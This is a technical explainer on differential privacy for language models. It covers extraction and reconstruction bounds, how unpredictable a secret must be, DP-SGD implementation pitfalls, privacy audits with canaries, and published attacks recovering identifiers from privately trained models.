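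Bourne and Allison deal with this by letting the analyst choose which features of a record to measure. They report the minimum error as a fraction of the error of the best guess without the model, so 1 means the model is no help. At ε = 8, the fraction for pixels ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 on four image collections. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it was still 0.513 at ε = 16. The classifier's accuracy there was 96.1 percent, only one point below that of a classifier trained without noise. For LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, the fraction was 0.588.

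These results show that an epsilon too large to protect membership can still prevent accurate reconstruction on average. The true minimum error is probably higher than the proven limit, because the proof splits each image into blocks and assumes that the attacker could use all the revealed bits on every block. However, the limit applies only to the average error over the population, and some individual images in the paper's tests had errors below it.

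Bourne and Allison tested only images, and average error is a poor measure for a phone number, where one wrong digit makes the answer useless. They themselves consider limits on the probability of success, like those of Hayes and colleagues, better suited to secrets that are harmful only when recovered almost exactly.

### Whether differential privacy limits extraction

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) question whether limits of this kind apply to language models. Differential privacy makes it hard to distinguish a model trained on a record from one that was not. They prove that this indistinguishability is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent extraction.

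Liu and colleagues' result depends on their definition of extraction, which counts a success whenever the model outputs a text from a protected list, even if the text is easy to guess. They point out that a publisher whose famous book appears in a chatbot's answers has a complaint regardless of how predictable the passage was. Their definition uses only the final probability of success, whereas reconstruction limits concern how much that probability rises above the baseline.

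To prove that indistinguishability is not sufficient, they compare two upper limits at δ = 0. Membership advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For a text with baseline p₀, the probability of extraction is at most

e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀).

At ε = 1 and p₀ = 1/2, the limits are 46 percent for membership advantage and 73 percent for extraction. The extraction limit is higher at every epsilon if p₀ is above one third.

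Comparing upper limits doesn't show that any model reaches them, but a simple example supports the same conclusion. A language model that never trained on the company's email has an ε of 0 for that email, but it will still complete "Please let me know if you have any" with "questions". If that sentence is on the protected list, the extraction succeeds even though the model has revealed nothing about the company. In tests, Liu and colleagues found that both fine-tuned and pretrained models could easily produce some passages that had not been in the training data.

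Preventing extraction also doesn't require indistinguishability, because an attacker can detect that a text was in the training data without being able to extract it. Che and colleagues trained a language model on a secret chosen from 256 equally likely sequences. A test based on the model's predictions always recognized the secret, but the model's most likely completion was wrong, and a list of 16 guesses contained the secret in only 1 of 16 trials.

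Liu and colleagues therefore propose measuring extraction directly. They call a model (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it output any protected passage of l tokens. To estimate b, they feed the passage to the model and record how highly it ranks each correct next token. A token ranked third can't have a probability above 1/3, because two other tokens are at least as likely. If the tokens in a four-token passage rank 1, 2, 1 and 4, the chance of producing the passage is at most 1/8, so b is at least 3 and the attacker needs at least eight queries on average.

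The company can use this to test its finished model, but only if it has the protected texts. It also has to account for the number of texts on the list, because an attacker who will accept any one of 1,000 equally protected passages may need only about a thousandth as many queries as one who wants a specific passage.

### The extraction threshold

Che and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their version of the attack, the attacker can send the model any number of prompts and then submit up to m guesses at the secret. They prove that the probability that at least one guess is right is at most 1 − f(κ), where κ is now the probability that the best m guesses made without the model would include the secret.

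The developer picks an acceptable risk, τ. If δ = 0 and τ is at most one half, every algorithm with the given ε keeps the risk at or below τ as long as the baseline κ is at most τ/e^ε. At ε = 8, a baseline of about 1 in 298,000 or less keeps the risk at or below 1 percent.

Differential privacy alone gives no such assurance above the threshold. To prove this, Che and colleagues constructed an algorithm that releases a list of candidates and includes the true secret as often as the guarantee permits. Real training may leak much less than this algorithm, but a developer would need evidence beyond epsilon to show that it does.

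The two papers' mathematical results are consistent, but their targets differ. A private model can emit a text with a probability above τ only if the text's baseline is above Che and colleagues' threshold, and the predictable texts in Liu and colleagues' argument meet that condition. For a text with a baseline of one half at ε = 1, Che and colleagues' limit is 82 percent and Liu and colleagues' is 73 percent, so the model could still usually output it under either limit. For a secret with a baseline of 1 in 10 million at ε = 8, both papers' formulas give a limit of 0.03 percent.

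A publisher therefore can't rely on epsilon to keep a famous passage out of a chatbot's answers, but Alice can rely on it to protect a secret that would be hard to guess without her record.

Liu and colleagues also object that a limit based on the baseline is useful only if somebody can estimate the baseline, which is difficult for ordinary language. The comparison above does not answer this objection, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not remove the difficulty, especially when different training texts overlap in content.

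### How unpredictable a secret must be

The baseline is easy to calculate for random digits. Che and colleagues turn their threshold into a rule about min-entropy, H = log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the secret's most likely value.

No value is more likely than 2^(−H), so m guesses without the model succeed with probability at most m · 2^(−H). At δ = 0, the model can multiply this by at most e^ε. Requiring the result to be no more than τ and taking logarithms gives

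H ≥ ε log2 e + log2(m/τ).

For one guess and a risk of 1 percent, the last term is log2 100, or 6.6 bits. An ε of 2 adds 2.9 bits, for a total of about 9.5. An ε of 8 adds 11.5, for a total of about 18.2. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, which is enough at ε = 2 but not at ε = 8. Seven random digits have 23.3 bits, which is enough at both.

The rule also gives the largest ε that keeps the risk at or below 1 percent, assuming all values of the secret are equally likely.

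| Secret | Bits | Largest ε for one guess | Largest ε for 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 diagnoses | 6.6 | 0 | none |
| Four random digits | 13.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Seven random digits | 23.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Ten random digits | 33.2 | 18.4 | 13.8 |

Only guesses the attacker can act on count. Someone who can dial 100 numbers to see who answers gets 100 guesses at Alice's phone number, and with that many guesses, seven random digits fail the rule at ε = 8. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs allows only three guesses.

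A secret can fail the rule without being exposed. Suppose the company trains with Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, which gives μ of about 1.67. The full trade-off curve then lowers the requirement from 18.2 bits to about 14.9. The PIN still fails, but its risk is at most 2 percent, compared with a bound of 30 percent from ε alone.

The rule is exact when all values are equally likely. For uneven distributions, it is sufficient but can be stricter than necessary. The developer also has to find the most likely value. If one person in ten chose 1234 as a PIN, min-entropy would be 3.3 bits, and a single guess would succeed 10 percent of the time without any model.

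Che and colleagues illustrated the effect of an uneven distribution with a simple algorithm that released noisy counts at ε = 1. An attacker with four guesses found a secret with 2.5 bits of min-entropy 41 percent of the time, but one with 10 bits only about 1 percent of the time. Without the release, guessing the four most likely values would have found the 2.5-bit secret about 36 percent of the time, so the release added only about 5 percentage points.

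For text, min-entropy depends on the easiest text to guess in a given context, whatever Alice actually wrote. Estimating it from the probability a language model assigns to Alice's words can therefore badly overstate it. In one of Che and colleagues' tests, 140 of 240 artificial secrets looked unpredictable enough by this measure but failed once a search found the most likely alternative.

### Copies and clues from context

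If the secret appears in k records, the epsilon term in the rule becomes kε log2 e, because the guarantee is weaker for a group of records than for one. At ε = 2, seven random digits satisfy the rule with up to five copies but not with six. At ε = 8, they fail with two. A secret repeated in Alice's fifty email signatures would need about 584 bits to satisfy the rule at ε = 8 per email, equivalent to a 176-digit phone number.

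Clues from other sources reduce the entropy. Alice's ten-digit office number would have 33.2 bits if it were random, but it has only 13.3 for an attacker who knows the six digits shared by all the company's numbers, and 3.3 for one who also knows her department's block of ten extensions. In the last case, the baseline is already above the acceptable risk.

The clues also include the other training records, because the guarantee assumes an informed attacker who has read them. If Bob's reply quotes Alice's phone number, this attacker knows the number before seeing the model. The number then has no entropy left, and the limit for Alice's record alone gives no useful bound on its recovery. To get a limit for an attacker who has seen neither email, the company has to treat the two emails as copies and double the epsilon.

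How well Alice's letter is protected depends on which part of it the attacker wants. Suppose the letter has ten sentences, each with 1,000 equally likely wordings independent of the others. The exact text then has about 100 bits of entropy, far more than the 18.2 that the rule requires at ε = 8. If the attacker wants only the diagnosis, and there are 100 equally likely ones, the secret has 6.6 bits. One guess is right 1 percent of the time without the model and at most 7.4 percent of the time with a model trained at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97 percent from epsilon alone, or about 26 percent if the company can show that μ is 1.67.

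## Check the training run and audit its epsilon

All of these limits depend on the company training the model the way its privacy accountant assumes. The accountant calculates epsilon from the noise level and sampling rate entered into it, whether or not the training program used those values. Some mistakes raise the true epsilon without visibly affecting the model. The company can look for them by checking its code and records. It can also audit the training by attacking its own models to measure how much they reveal.

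### Shuffled batches

The usual epsilon calculation for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch with probability q, independently of every other record and every other batch. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into equal batches and works through them in order, which is faster for large datasets and suits hardware that needs fixed batch sizes. Developers often shuffle but report the epsilon for random sampling. Abadi and colleagues said in their 2016 paper that they shuffled in practice and assumed random sampling to make the analysis easier.

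In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared random sampling with shuffling for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Epsilon is below 1.96 with random sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, almost the same as if the attacker knew the order of the records. The factor e^ε rises from about 7 to more than 59,000. More noise makes the gap less serious. At σ = 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with random sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

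Random sampling protects Alice partly because training may never use her email, whereas shuffling uses it exactly once.

Equal batch sizes also help the attacker find the batch that contains Alice's email. Suppose each batch holds 100 emails, her email adds 1 to the sum of the gradients, and every other email subtracts 1. Before noise is added, the batch with her email sums to −98 and every other batch sums to −100. If a blank replaced her email, that batch would sum to −99. Under random sampling, the other emails enter batches independently of hers, so they don't help the attacker locate it.

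*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 combinations of settings from two published projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The language model project did not mention shuffling, but its code used a standard data loader that shuffles. Four of its training runs had stated epsilons of about 3, but the audits found lower bounds on epsilon of 9.8 to 12.7.

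These figures assume a worst-case attacker who controls every gradient in the dataset, and the researchers obtained them by simulating the noisy sums instead of retraining the language models. When they audited real training of small models with an attacker who could insert only one gradient, the result stayed below the stated epsilon. An ordinary attacker may therefore gain little from the shuffling. But a differential privacy guarantee must hold in the worst case, so a stated epsilon of 3 is wrong if the true value is above 9.8.

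Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly, for example by grouping records into fixed batches and shuffling only the order of the batches. Annamalai and colleagues measured an epsilon of at least 1.0 for this kind of shuffling when the stated epsilon was 0.1.

The company can fix the problem by sampling at random, as the calculation assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for large datasets by preparing the batches on many machines in parallel. The company can instead assign each record to one random batch per pass, independently of the other records. This resembles shuffling but is easier to analyse. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) proves limits for this scheme. With σ = 1 and one pass over about 11.4 million records in 1.14 million batches, the true-positive rate of any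 membership test is at most one percentage point above its false-positive rate.

### Uncounted tuning runs

Before the final run, developers usually try several learning rates, batch sizes and clipping lengths. Suppose the company trains 20 models on staff email at ε = 8 each and releases the one that predicts held-out email best. The simplest way to calculate the total ε is to add up all 20 values, which gives 160, even though nobody outside the company sees the other 19 models.

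The coin-flip survey shows why discarding the other results does not remove their privacy loss. Suppose a respondent answers ten times with fresh coin flips, and the analyst publishes a yes if any of the ten answers was yes. The probability of a published no is (3/4)^10, or 5.6 percent, if the true answer is no, and (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, if it is yes. The ratio of these probabilities is 3^10, which is exactly the composition rule's limit for publishing all ten answers.

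This is a worst case, and a more careful calculation can often prove a much smaller total for choosing the best of several runs. The company can also avoid this privacy loss by tuning on public text, such as the Enron emails, and using the private data only for the final run. An audit of the final run will not detect uncounted tuning, because it starts with settings the company has already chosen. Alice would have to ask how the company chose them and whether its ε of 8 includes the trial runs.

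### Errors in code and in rounding

A program can also clip gradients or add noise incorrectly. If a programmer divides the noise by the batch size twice, with batches of 330 and an intended σ of 4, the real noise level is 4/330, or about 0.012. The privacy accountant still receives σ = 4 and returns the same epsilon. The model will probably be more accurate than the company expected, so the error is easy to mistake for an improvement. Clipping the average gradient instead of each example's gradient is another serious error.

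Annamalai and colleagues note that errors like these have greatly weakened protection in real DP-SGD programs and made realistic attacks possible. An audit can often detect such errors, because they make it easy to recognize a record that the noise should hide.

*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists two further sources of error outside the algorithm's mathematics. One is poor handling of the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the noise, so the company has to keep the seed secret and use a cryptographic random number generator.

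The other is floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to store fractions. The proof for Gaussian noise assumes the noise can take any real value, but a computer can represent only finitely many. Some results of adding noise to a number are therefore impossible, and which ones can depend on the original number. If one dataset can produce an output that its neighbour can't, that output reveals which of the two the program used. Multiplying a probability of zero by e^ε still gives zero, so no epsilon covers this case.

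The remedy is to round the true value to a fixed grid and add noise from a distribution defined on that grid, so that neighbouring datasets can produce the same outputs. Well-maintained privacy libraries include such noise generators. The company should check for this flaw by reviewing its code, since an audit based only on a model's predictions would probably not detect it.

### How an audit works

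An audit uses canaries, artificial records that the auditor adds to the training data. A canary for the company's model might be an email with an invented phone number. The basic procedure is a repeated membership test:

1. Write a canary.
2. Train many models on the same data with the same settings, and include the canary in a random half of them.
3. Give each model a score, such as the probability it assigns to the canary's text.
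4. Use some of the models to choose a threshold, and guess "in" for every score above it.
5. Count the right and wrong guesses on the remaining models, and convert the error rates into a lower limit on epsilon.

The last step checks the attack's results against the definition of differential privacy, which requires any attack's true-positive rate to be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus delta. If the attack exceeds this limit at the stated epsilon, that epsilon must be wrong.

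Suppose that after choosing a threshold, the company tests 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it. The attack guesses "in" for 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. The ratio of the two rates is 30, which suggests an epsilon of ln 30, or 3.4. But the attacker may have been lucky, so auditors use confidence intervals. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate them from counts, gives 95 percent intervals whose ends put the true-positive rate at 27.2 percent or more and the false-positive rate at 1.83 percent or less. With δ = 0.00001, the lower limit is

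ε ≥ ln((0.272 − 0.00001)/0.0183) ≈ 2.7.

Each of these two limits is wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time, so the result holds with at least 95 percent confidence. The result refutes a stated epsilon of 2 but is consistent with one of 8.

The threshold has to come from separate models because an auditor who tries hundreds of thresholds on the same 2,000 models will find one that works well by chance.

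This audit could not have refuted an epsilon of 8. Even if the attack had made no mistakes, the interval would have included error rates of up to 0.37 percent, which puts the lower limit on epsilon at 5.6. To show that epsilon is above 8, the company would need about 11,000 models of each kind and a perfect attack.

The same counts say more about μ, the single number that describes a Gaussian trade-off curve. If an algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, then

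μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(true-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate).

The ends of the same intervals give a μ of at least 1.48. If the training run's curve is exactly Gaussian, this corresponds to an epsilon of about 7 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 2.7 from the direct calculation. A single epsilon and delta allow far more successful attacks than Gaussian noise does, so an ordinary success rate is weak evidence against a claimed epsilon but can be strong evidence against a claimed μ. The higher figure depends on the curve being Gaussian, and a coding error could make that false.

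### Audits in a single training run

Training thousands of language models is too expensive for most developers. In 2023, researchers proposed an audit that needs only one training run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The auditor writes many canaries, perhaps 1,000, and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and skips those in between.

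The Clopper-Pearson intervals do not apply here because they require independent trials. Xiang and colleagues point out that all the guesses come from the same model, so one unlucky draw of noise can affect many of them. The one-run method instead relies on the separate coin flip that decided whether each canary went into the data. Differential privacy limits how well the model can reveal any one of those flips. With δ = 0, for any k, the chance of at least k correct guesses is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the maximum for guessing membership decided by a fair coin.

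If an auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right, epsilon is at least about 1.6 with 95 percent confidence. If all 100 are right, epsilon is at least about 3.05 with 99 percent confidence, or 2.99 once the calculation includes a delta of 0.00001. This is the highest lower limit that any canary or attack can produce with 100 guesses at 99 percent confidence.

One-run audits save a lot of computing but usually give weaker results. Xiang and colleagues show that the two main methods understate the privacy loss even for plain Gaussian noise, where the exact value is known. Their own method accounts for the auditor reporting only the most confident guesses, and it reaches the known value.

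Better canaries also help. Boglioni and colleagues optimized the pixels of image canaries to make membership easier to detect, which more than doubled the audited epsilon in some tests.

A developer normally has to plan an audit before training, because the canaries must go into the data. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes a way to audit a finished model. Training data from the web often contains random strings in a fixed format, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. An auditor who knows which of these strings were in the data can generate new ones in the same format and test whether the model treats the two groups differently.

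### Audits of language models

For years, developers mostly used random text as canaries in language models, and they concluded that the models memorized little. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, suspected that these canaries were hard to memorize. They built each canary from ordinary text followed by one secret token, and tried several ways of choosing the token. Adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary and using them only in canaries usually worked best. Such a token's parameters are trained only if the canary is in the data, so the model behaves noticeably differently when the canary is included.

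In tests without differential privacy on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the attack detected 49.6 percent of the included canaries with the new tokens and only 4.2 percent with random tokens, both at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. They ran one-run audits with 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses, replacing the ordinary openings with random tokens because that made the canaries easier to detect. The table shows the average lower limit over four set-ups, which used two fine-tuning methods on each of two datasets (dialogues and restaurant descriptions).

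| Secret token in the canary (Panda and colleagues) | Audited ε, 95% confidence | Audited ε, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Pair of tokens that rarely occur together | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Rare token | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Token the model considers unlikely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Random token | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Auditing with the new tokens detected leakage that an auditor using only random tokens could have reported as almost nothing. The highest measured epsilon in any of the four set-ups was still 1.29, well below the stated 4.

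The result also depended on how often each canary appeared in training. In the main tests, each one appeared in about 100 batches. When Panda and colleagues shortened training so that each appeared in about one batch, and reduced the noise to keep epsilon at 4, the audit's lower limit was zero.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) wanted canaries that looked more like real data. They asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to write emails that could have come from a large American energy company around the year 2000. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 0.8, the results read like office email about pipelines and rail deliveries, but at 3 they looked almost like random tokens.

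They wrote 6,000 canaries for each temperature and inserted a random 3,000 into the Enron emails. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on this data without differential privacy. Each canary's score was its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the original model. The subtraction matters because some emails are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them.

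Mitchell and colleagues used these scores to estimate μ at many thresholds and took the highest value. They computed a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the scores. With 3,000 canaries in each group, a perfect attack would give a value of 7.17. Their high-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership results of any type tested, whether each canary appeared once or 30 times. When each canary appeared ten times, the attack identified the most unusual ones perfectly.

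The best canary depended on the attack. In a second test, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and counted how often it completed the next ten correctly or almost correctly. Canaries with temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 worked best, because a model is more likely to produce text to which it already assigns a fairly high probability. An audit that uses only very strange canaries may therefore underestimate how easily an attacker could recover a normal-looking email.

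The canaries contain nothing private, so the company can also repeat them without putting anyone at risk. It could insert some of them fifty times each to measure the risk to Alice's phone number, which appears in fifty of her email signatures.

Some companies keep the fine-tuned model secret and release only text it generates. To test this practice, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned model, fine-tuned a second copy of Gemma 3 on them, and ran the same attacks on the second model. A canary can slightly change the wording of thousands of generated emails without appearing in any of them, and the second model learns the combined effect.

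This method detected far more than an earlier one based on counts of word pairs, and it recovered the endings of some canaries. Releasing only generated text still gave substantial protection compared with releasing the model. But the company can't assume the text is safe to publish just because a model generated it.

The 12-billion-parameter results show what can leak without differential privacy, so they do not test any stated epsilon. Mitchell and colleagues also trained the one-billion-parameter version with DP-SGD, but set σ to only 1/256. The proven guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or about 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often training used each record, and both values are too large to guarantee any useful privacy.

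In practice, even this tiny amount of noise clearly reduced memorization, and every older type of canary gave a μ below 1.35. A μ of 1.35 corresponds to a true-positive rate of 75 percent with 25 percent false positives, the same rates as in the coin-flip survey. Some of the new canaries gave a higher μ, so an auditor who used only the older ones would have missed the leak.

### Why audited epsilons are lower than stated ones

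An audited epsilon can fall below the stated one because the attack is weak. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that the strongest membership attacks take a lot of compute because they train many reference models for comparison, and that attacks needing less compute are unreliable. The number of guesses can also limit the result. In the audits of GPT-2, even a perfect attack could not have produced an audited epsilon above 2.99 at 99 percent confidence, while the stated epsilon was 4.

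Another possible reason is loose accounting. For the single-pass run with σ = 0.5 and random sampling, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues found that an older type of accountant gives an upper bound on epsilon of 3.43, while a newer one gives 1.96. Better calculations have removed most of this excess for an attacker who sees every training step. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) note in *The Last Iterate Advantage* that audits in that setting can match the proven epsilon.

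Most real attackers see only the final model, but the standard proof calculates epsilon as if they saw every step. In the single-pass run, Alice's email enters one batch on average and can add at most C to its sum, against noise of 0.5C. An attacker who sees every step can look for one sum that stands out by twice the typical noise. If the final model were just the total of all 10,000 noisy sums, her contribution would still be about C, but the noise would grow to 0.5C × √10,000, or 50C, making the email much harder to detect.

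Real models are more complicated than a total, because each gradient depends on the current parameters. Steinke and colleagues still used this simplification to estimate epsilon for an attacker who has only the final model. They compared the estimate with audits of Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, after private fine-tuning on dialogues.

| Batch size (Steinke and colleagues) | Stated ε | Estimated ε for the final model | Audited ε |
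|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The three models predicted text about equally well. The third model's stated epsilon is far higher than the first's, but the estimates and audits show almost no difference in privacy. If the estimate is right, hiding the earlier steps would explain the drop from 26 to 6 in the last row, and the weakness of the attack and the limits of the statistics would explain the remaining drop from 6 to 2.

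Steinke and colleagues constructed cases in which the estimate fails, so it is not a guarantee. In one, they chose the model and the other training records so that the final parameters stored a noisy copy of every earlier step. An audit of the final model then reached the full stated epsilon. They consider such a case very unlikely in normal training, but because it is possible, no general proof can replace 26 with 6 for every model and dataset. Until somebody proves a smaller epsilon for ordinary language models, the company should report 26 as its guarantee and 6 as an estimate.

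### What an audit can refute

If an audited epsilon is above the stated one, there is an error in the training, the accounting or the audit, apart from the small chance that the confidence interval failed. If it is below, the stated epsilon may still be wrong, because a better attack could find a larger leak. An audited epsilon of 1 therefore doesn't show that a model satisfies ε = 1, or even a stated ε of 8, since training with a true epsilon of 20 could pass the same audit. Audits that score text by the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, can also miss passages that the model would output when prompted.

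A company can even lower its audited epsilon deliberately. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual records during training. Neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, so the proven epsilon doesn't change. Canaries tend to be unusual records, so the filter removed many of them. In a wide range of tests on standard benchmarks, the audited epsilon fell to about zero, with little loss of accuracy.

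Modi and colleagues offer two explanations. The filtered training may be more private than its proof shows, or current audits may be unable to detect what it leaks. When they planted canaries designed to get past the filter, the audited epsilon was still lower than without the filter. This is good evidence that the filtered training protects unusual records against known attacks. But an ordinary work email from Alice would probably pass the filter and influence the model, so her guarantee would still be the proven epsilon, however low the audited epsilon is.

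## Read the results of attacks on privately trained language models

In attacks on privately trained language models with epsilons between 2 and 8, researchers have recovered anywhere from none to more than 80 percent of the facts they were looking for. Much of this variation comes from how often each fact occurred in the training data, how easy it was to guess, and what the attacker already had.

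### Exposure of a planted code

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure called exposure in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted a secret in the training data, ranked it among other possible secrets by how likely the model considered each one, and calculated

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true secret).

Exposure is about 10 bits if the true secret ranks first among 1,000 candidates and 1 bit if it ranks 500th. A secret the model has not memorized has an average exposure of about 1.44 bits, because it sometimes ranks near the top by luck. Carlini and colleagues found that training with noise reduced exposure even when epsilon was very large.

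Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They added about 92 copies of a sentence containing an eight-character code to a collection of Wikipedia text. These copies made up 0.25 percent of the training samples. When they fine-tuned all the parameters without noise, the model could output the full code. Differential privacy greatly reduced the code's exposure, even at a relatively high epsilon. It also made membership attacks much less successful, but lowering epsilon further had little effect on them.

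The noise protected the code against this particular attack, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. With 92 copies, even an ε of 1 per sample gives a simple group limit of 92, which is too large to rule anything out.

### Names and other identifiers at ε = 8

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, treating each sentence as a record. For the private models, they used ε = 8 and δ = 1/n, a higher δ than usually advised. They then generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and counted how many of the identifiers in the training data appeared. They left out any identifier that the original GPT-2 also produced, since the model could have learned it elsewhere.

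The widely quoted result that about 3 percent of identifiers still leaked comes from the collection of court cases. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large on all three collections.

| Text (Lukas and colleagues) | Identifiers recovered without privacy | Identifiers recovered at ε = 8 | Share of generated identifiers that were real at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
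| Enron email | 7.2% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 7.7% |

Differential privacy removed most of the leakage from the court cases but only about half of it from the reviews. The last column matters because an attacker has to work out which identifiers are real. For the court cases, about 97 of every 100 identifiers the private model produced were not in the training data.

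Identifiers that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, and the private models never produced one that had occurred only once. On Enron email, the private model produced some real email addresses but no real phone numbers. Lukas and colleagues note that email addresses usually resemble their owners' names, which makes them easier to produce.

In another test, an attacker did better when given a sentence with a name removed and a list of 100 candidates that included the right one. For the court cases, the attacker chose correctly 70 percent of the time when the model was trained without differential privacy and 8.3 percent of the time at ε = 8, compared with 1 percent for a random choice. With 500 candidates, the attacker still succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against the private model, compared with 0.2 percent for a random choice.

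The candidate test shows that the private model revealed something about individual sentences, even though a membership attack on the same kind of model did no better than chance.

### Names that a model can guess without the data

A later study of hospital records shows why Lukas and colleagues had to exclude what the original model already produced. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on 26,306 German discharge summaries. The task was to write a follow-up plan, so patients' names appeared in the text the model read but not in the text it had to produce.

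The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and had it continue with the most likely text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model completed names correctly 91 times, covering 15 distinct names. The original model, which had not been trained on the records, did so 25 times, also covering 15 distinct names.

An answer also counted as a match if it was any name in the dataset, even the wrong one for that patient. By this measure, the fine-tuned model had 11,754 matches and the original model had 9,638. Most of the matches therefore show only that the model can produce common German names.

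Fine-tuning with differential privacy, at epsilons between 2 and 8, reduced these matches by more than 60 percent, from 11,754 to at most about 4,700. That is fewer than half as many as the original model produced, but the private model can't have leaked less about the patients than a model that was not trained on their records. Repetition may explain part of the low count. Szep and colleagues noticed that private models sometimes repeated themselves when attacked, and repetitive text would contain fewer different names to match.

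The results also depended on the attack method. When the researchers drew 32 random continuations for each prompt instead of taking the most likely one, models later trained to withhold or forget names leaked considerably less than the differentially private ones.

In this experiment, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the attack produced it. Repetition seems to be a better predictor when the model has to learn to write the repeated text, as in the experiments of Lukas and colleagues.

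### Different leakage at the same epsilon

Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts of information. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, an older Meta model, on invented biographies of authors, written as questions and answers. They asked each model ten times what genre an author wrote in, and counted the attack as successful if any answer contained the right genre.

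At ε = 8, some models gave the right genre for more than 80 percent of the authors, while others leaked little about them. The original model was right for 13.5 percent. The models differed in batch size, number of training steps and learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The researchers compared only models that achieved at least 90 percent of the best model's improvement on held-out text, so those that leaked little had still learned their task.

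A score above 80 percent doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee covers one record at a time, and each record was one question and its answer. An author's genre appeared in an average of 3.65 records. In the dataset with the highest scores, the researchers had added three paraphrases of each record, which raises the average to about 15. The simple group limit is then about 117, which is too high for the guarantee to rule out any score.

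If each genre had appeared in only one record, the guarantee might have ruled out a score this high. With a baseline of 13.5 percent and a Gaussian trade-off curve that matches the reported epsilon and delta, an attacker could succeed at most about 74 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because fine-tuning on other authors could raise the baseline by teaching the model which genres are common.

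Another of their experiments supports the idea that the paraphrases increased leakage. When they doubled the dataset by paraphrasing every record, which repeated the same facts, the models leaked more. When they doubled it by adding new authors, which made each fact a smaller part of the training data, the models leaked less than those trained on the original dataset.

Models trained on the same dataset, with the same epsilon and the same copies of the record, still leaked different amounts, so repetition can't explain the difference. The learning rate had the largest effect. In tests with GPT-2 on Enron email, doubling the learning rate increased leakage about four times as much as doubling the batch size did.

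The privacy accountant doesn't use the learning rate. Suppose the company trains two models with the same noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, but sets the learning rate of one to zero. That model never changes, so it reveals nothing about Alice's email, yet both models have a stated ε of 8. The guarantee has to cover every learning rate, so a model trained with a low one may leak far less than ε allows.

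Two shortcuts in the experiments may also have contributed. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but calculated epsilon as if they had sampled it at random. The error this causes depends on the noise level and batch size, so the models' true epsilons may not have been equal. The epsilon calculation also left out the privacy loss from trying many settings.

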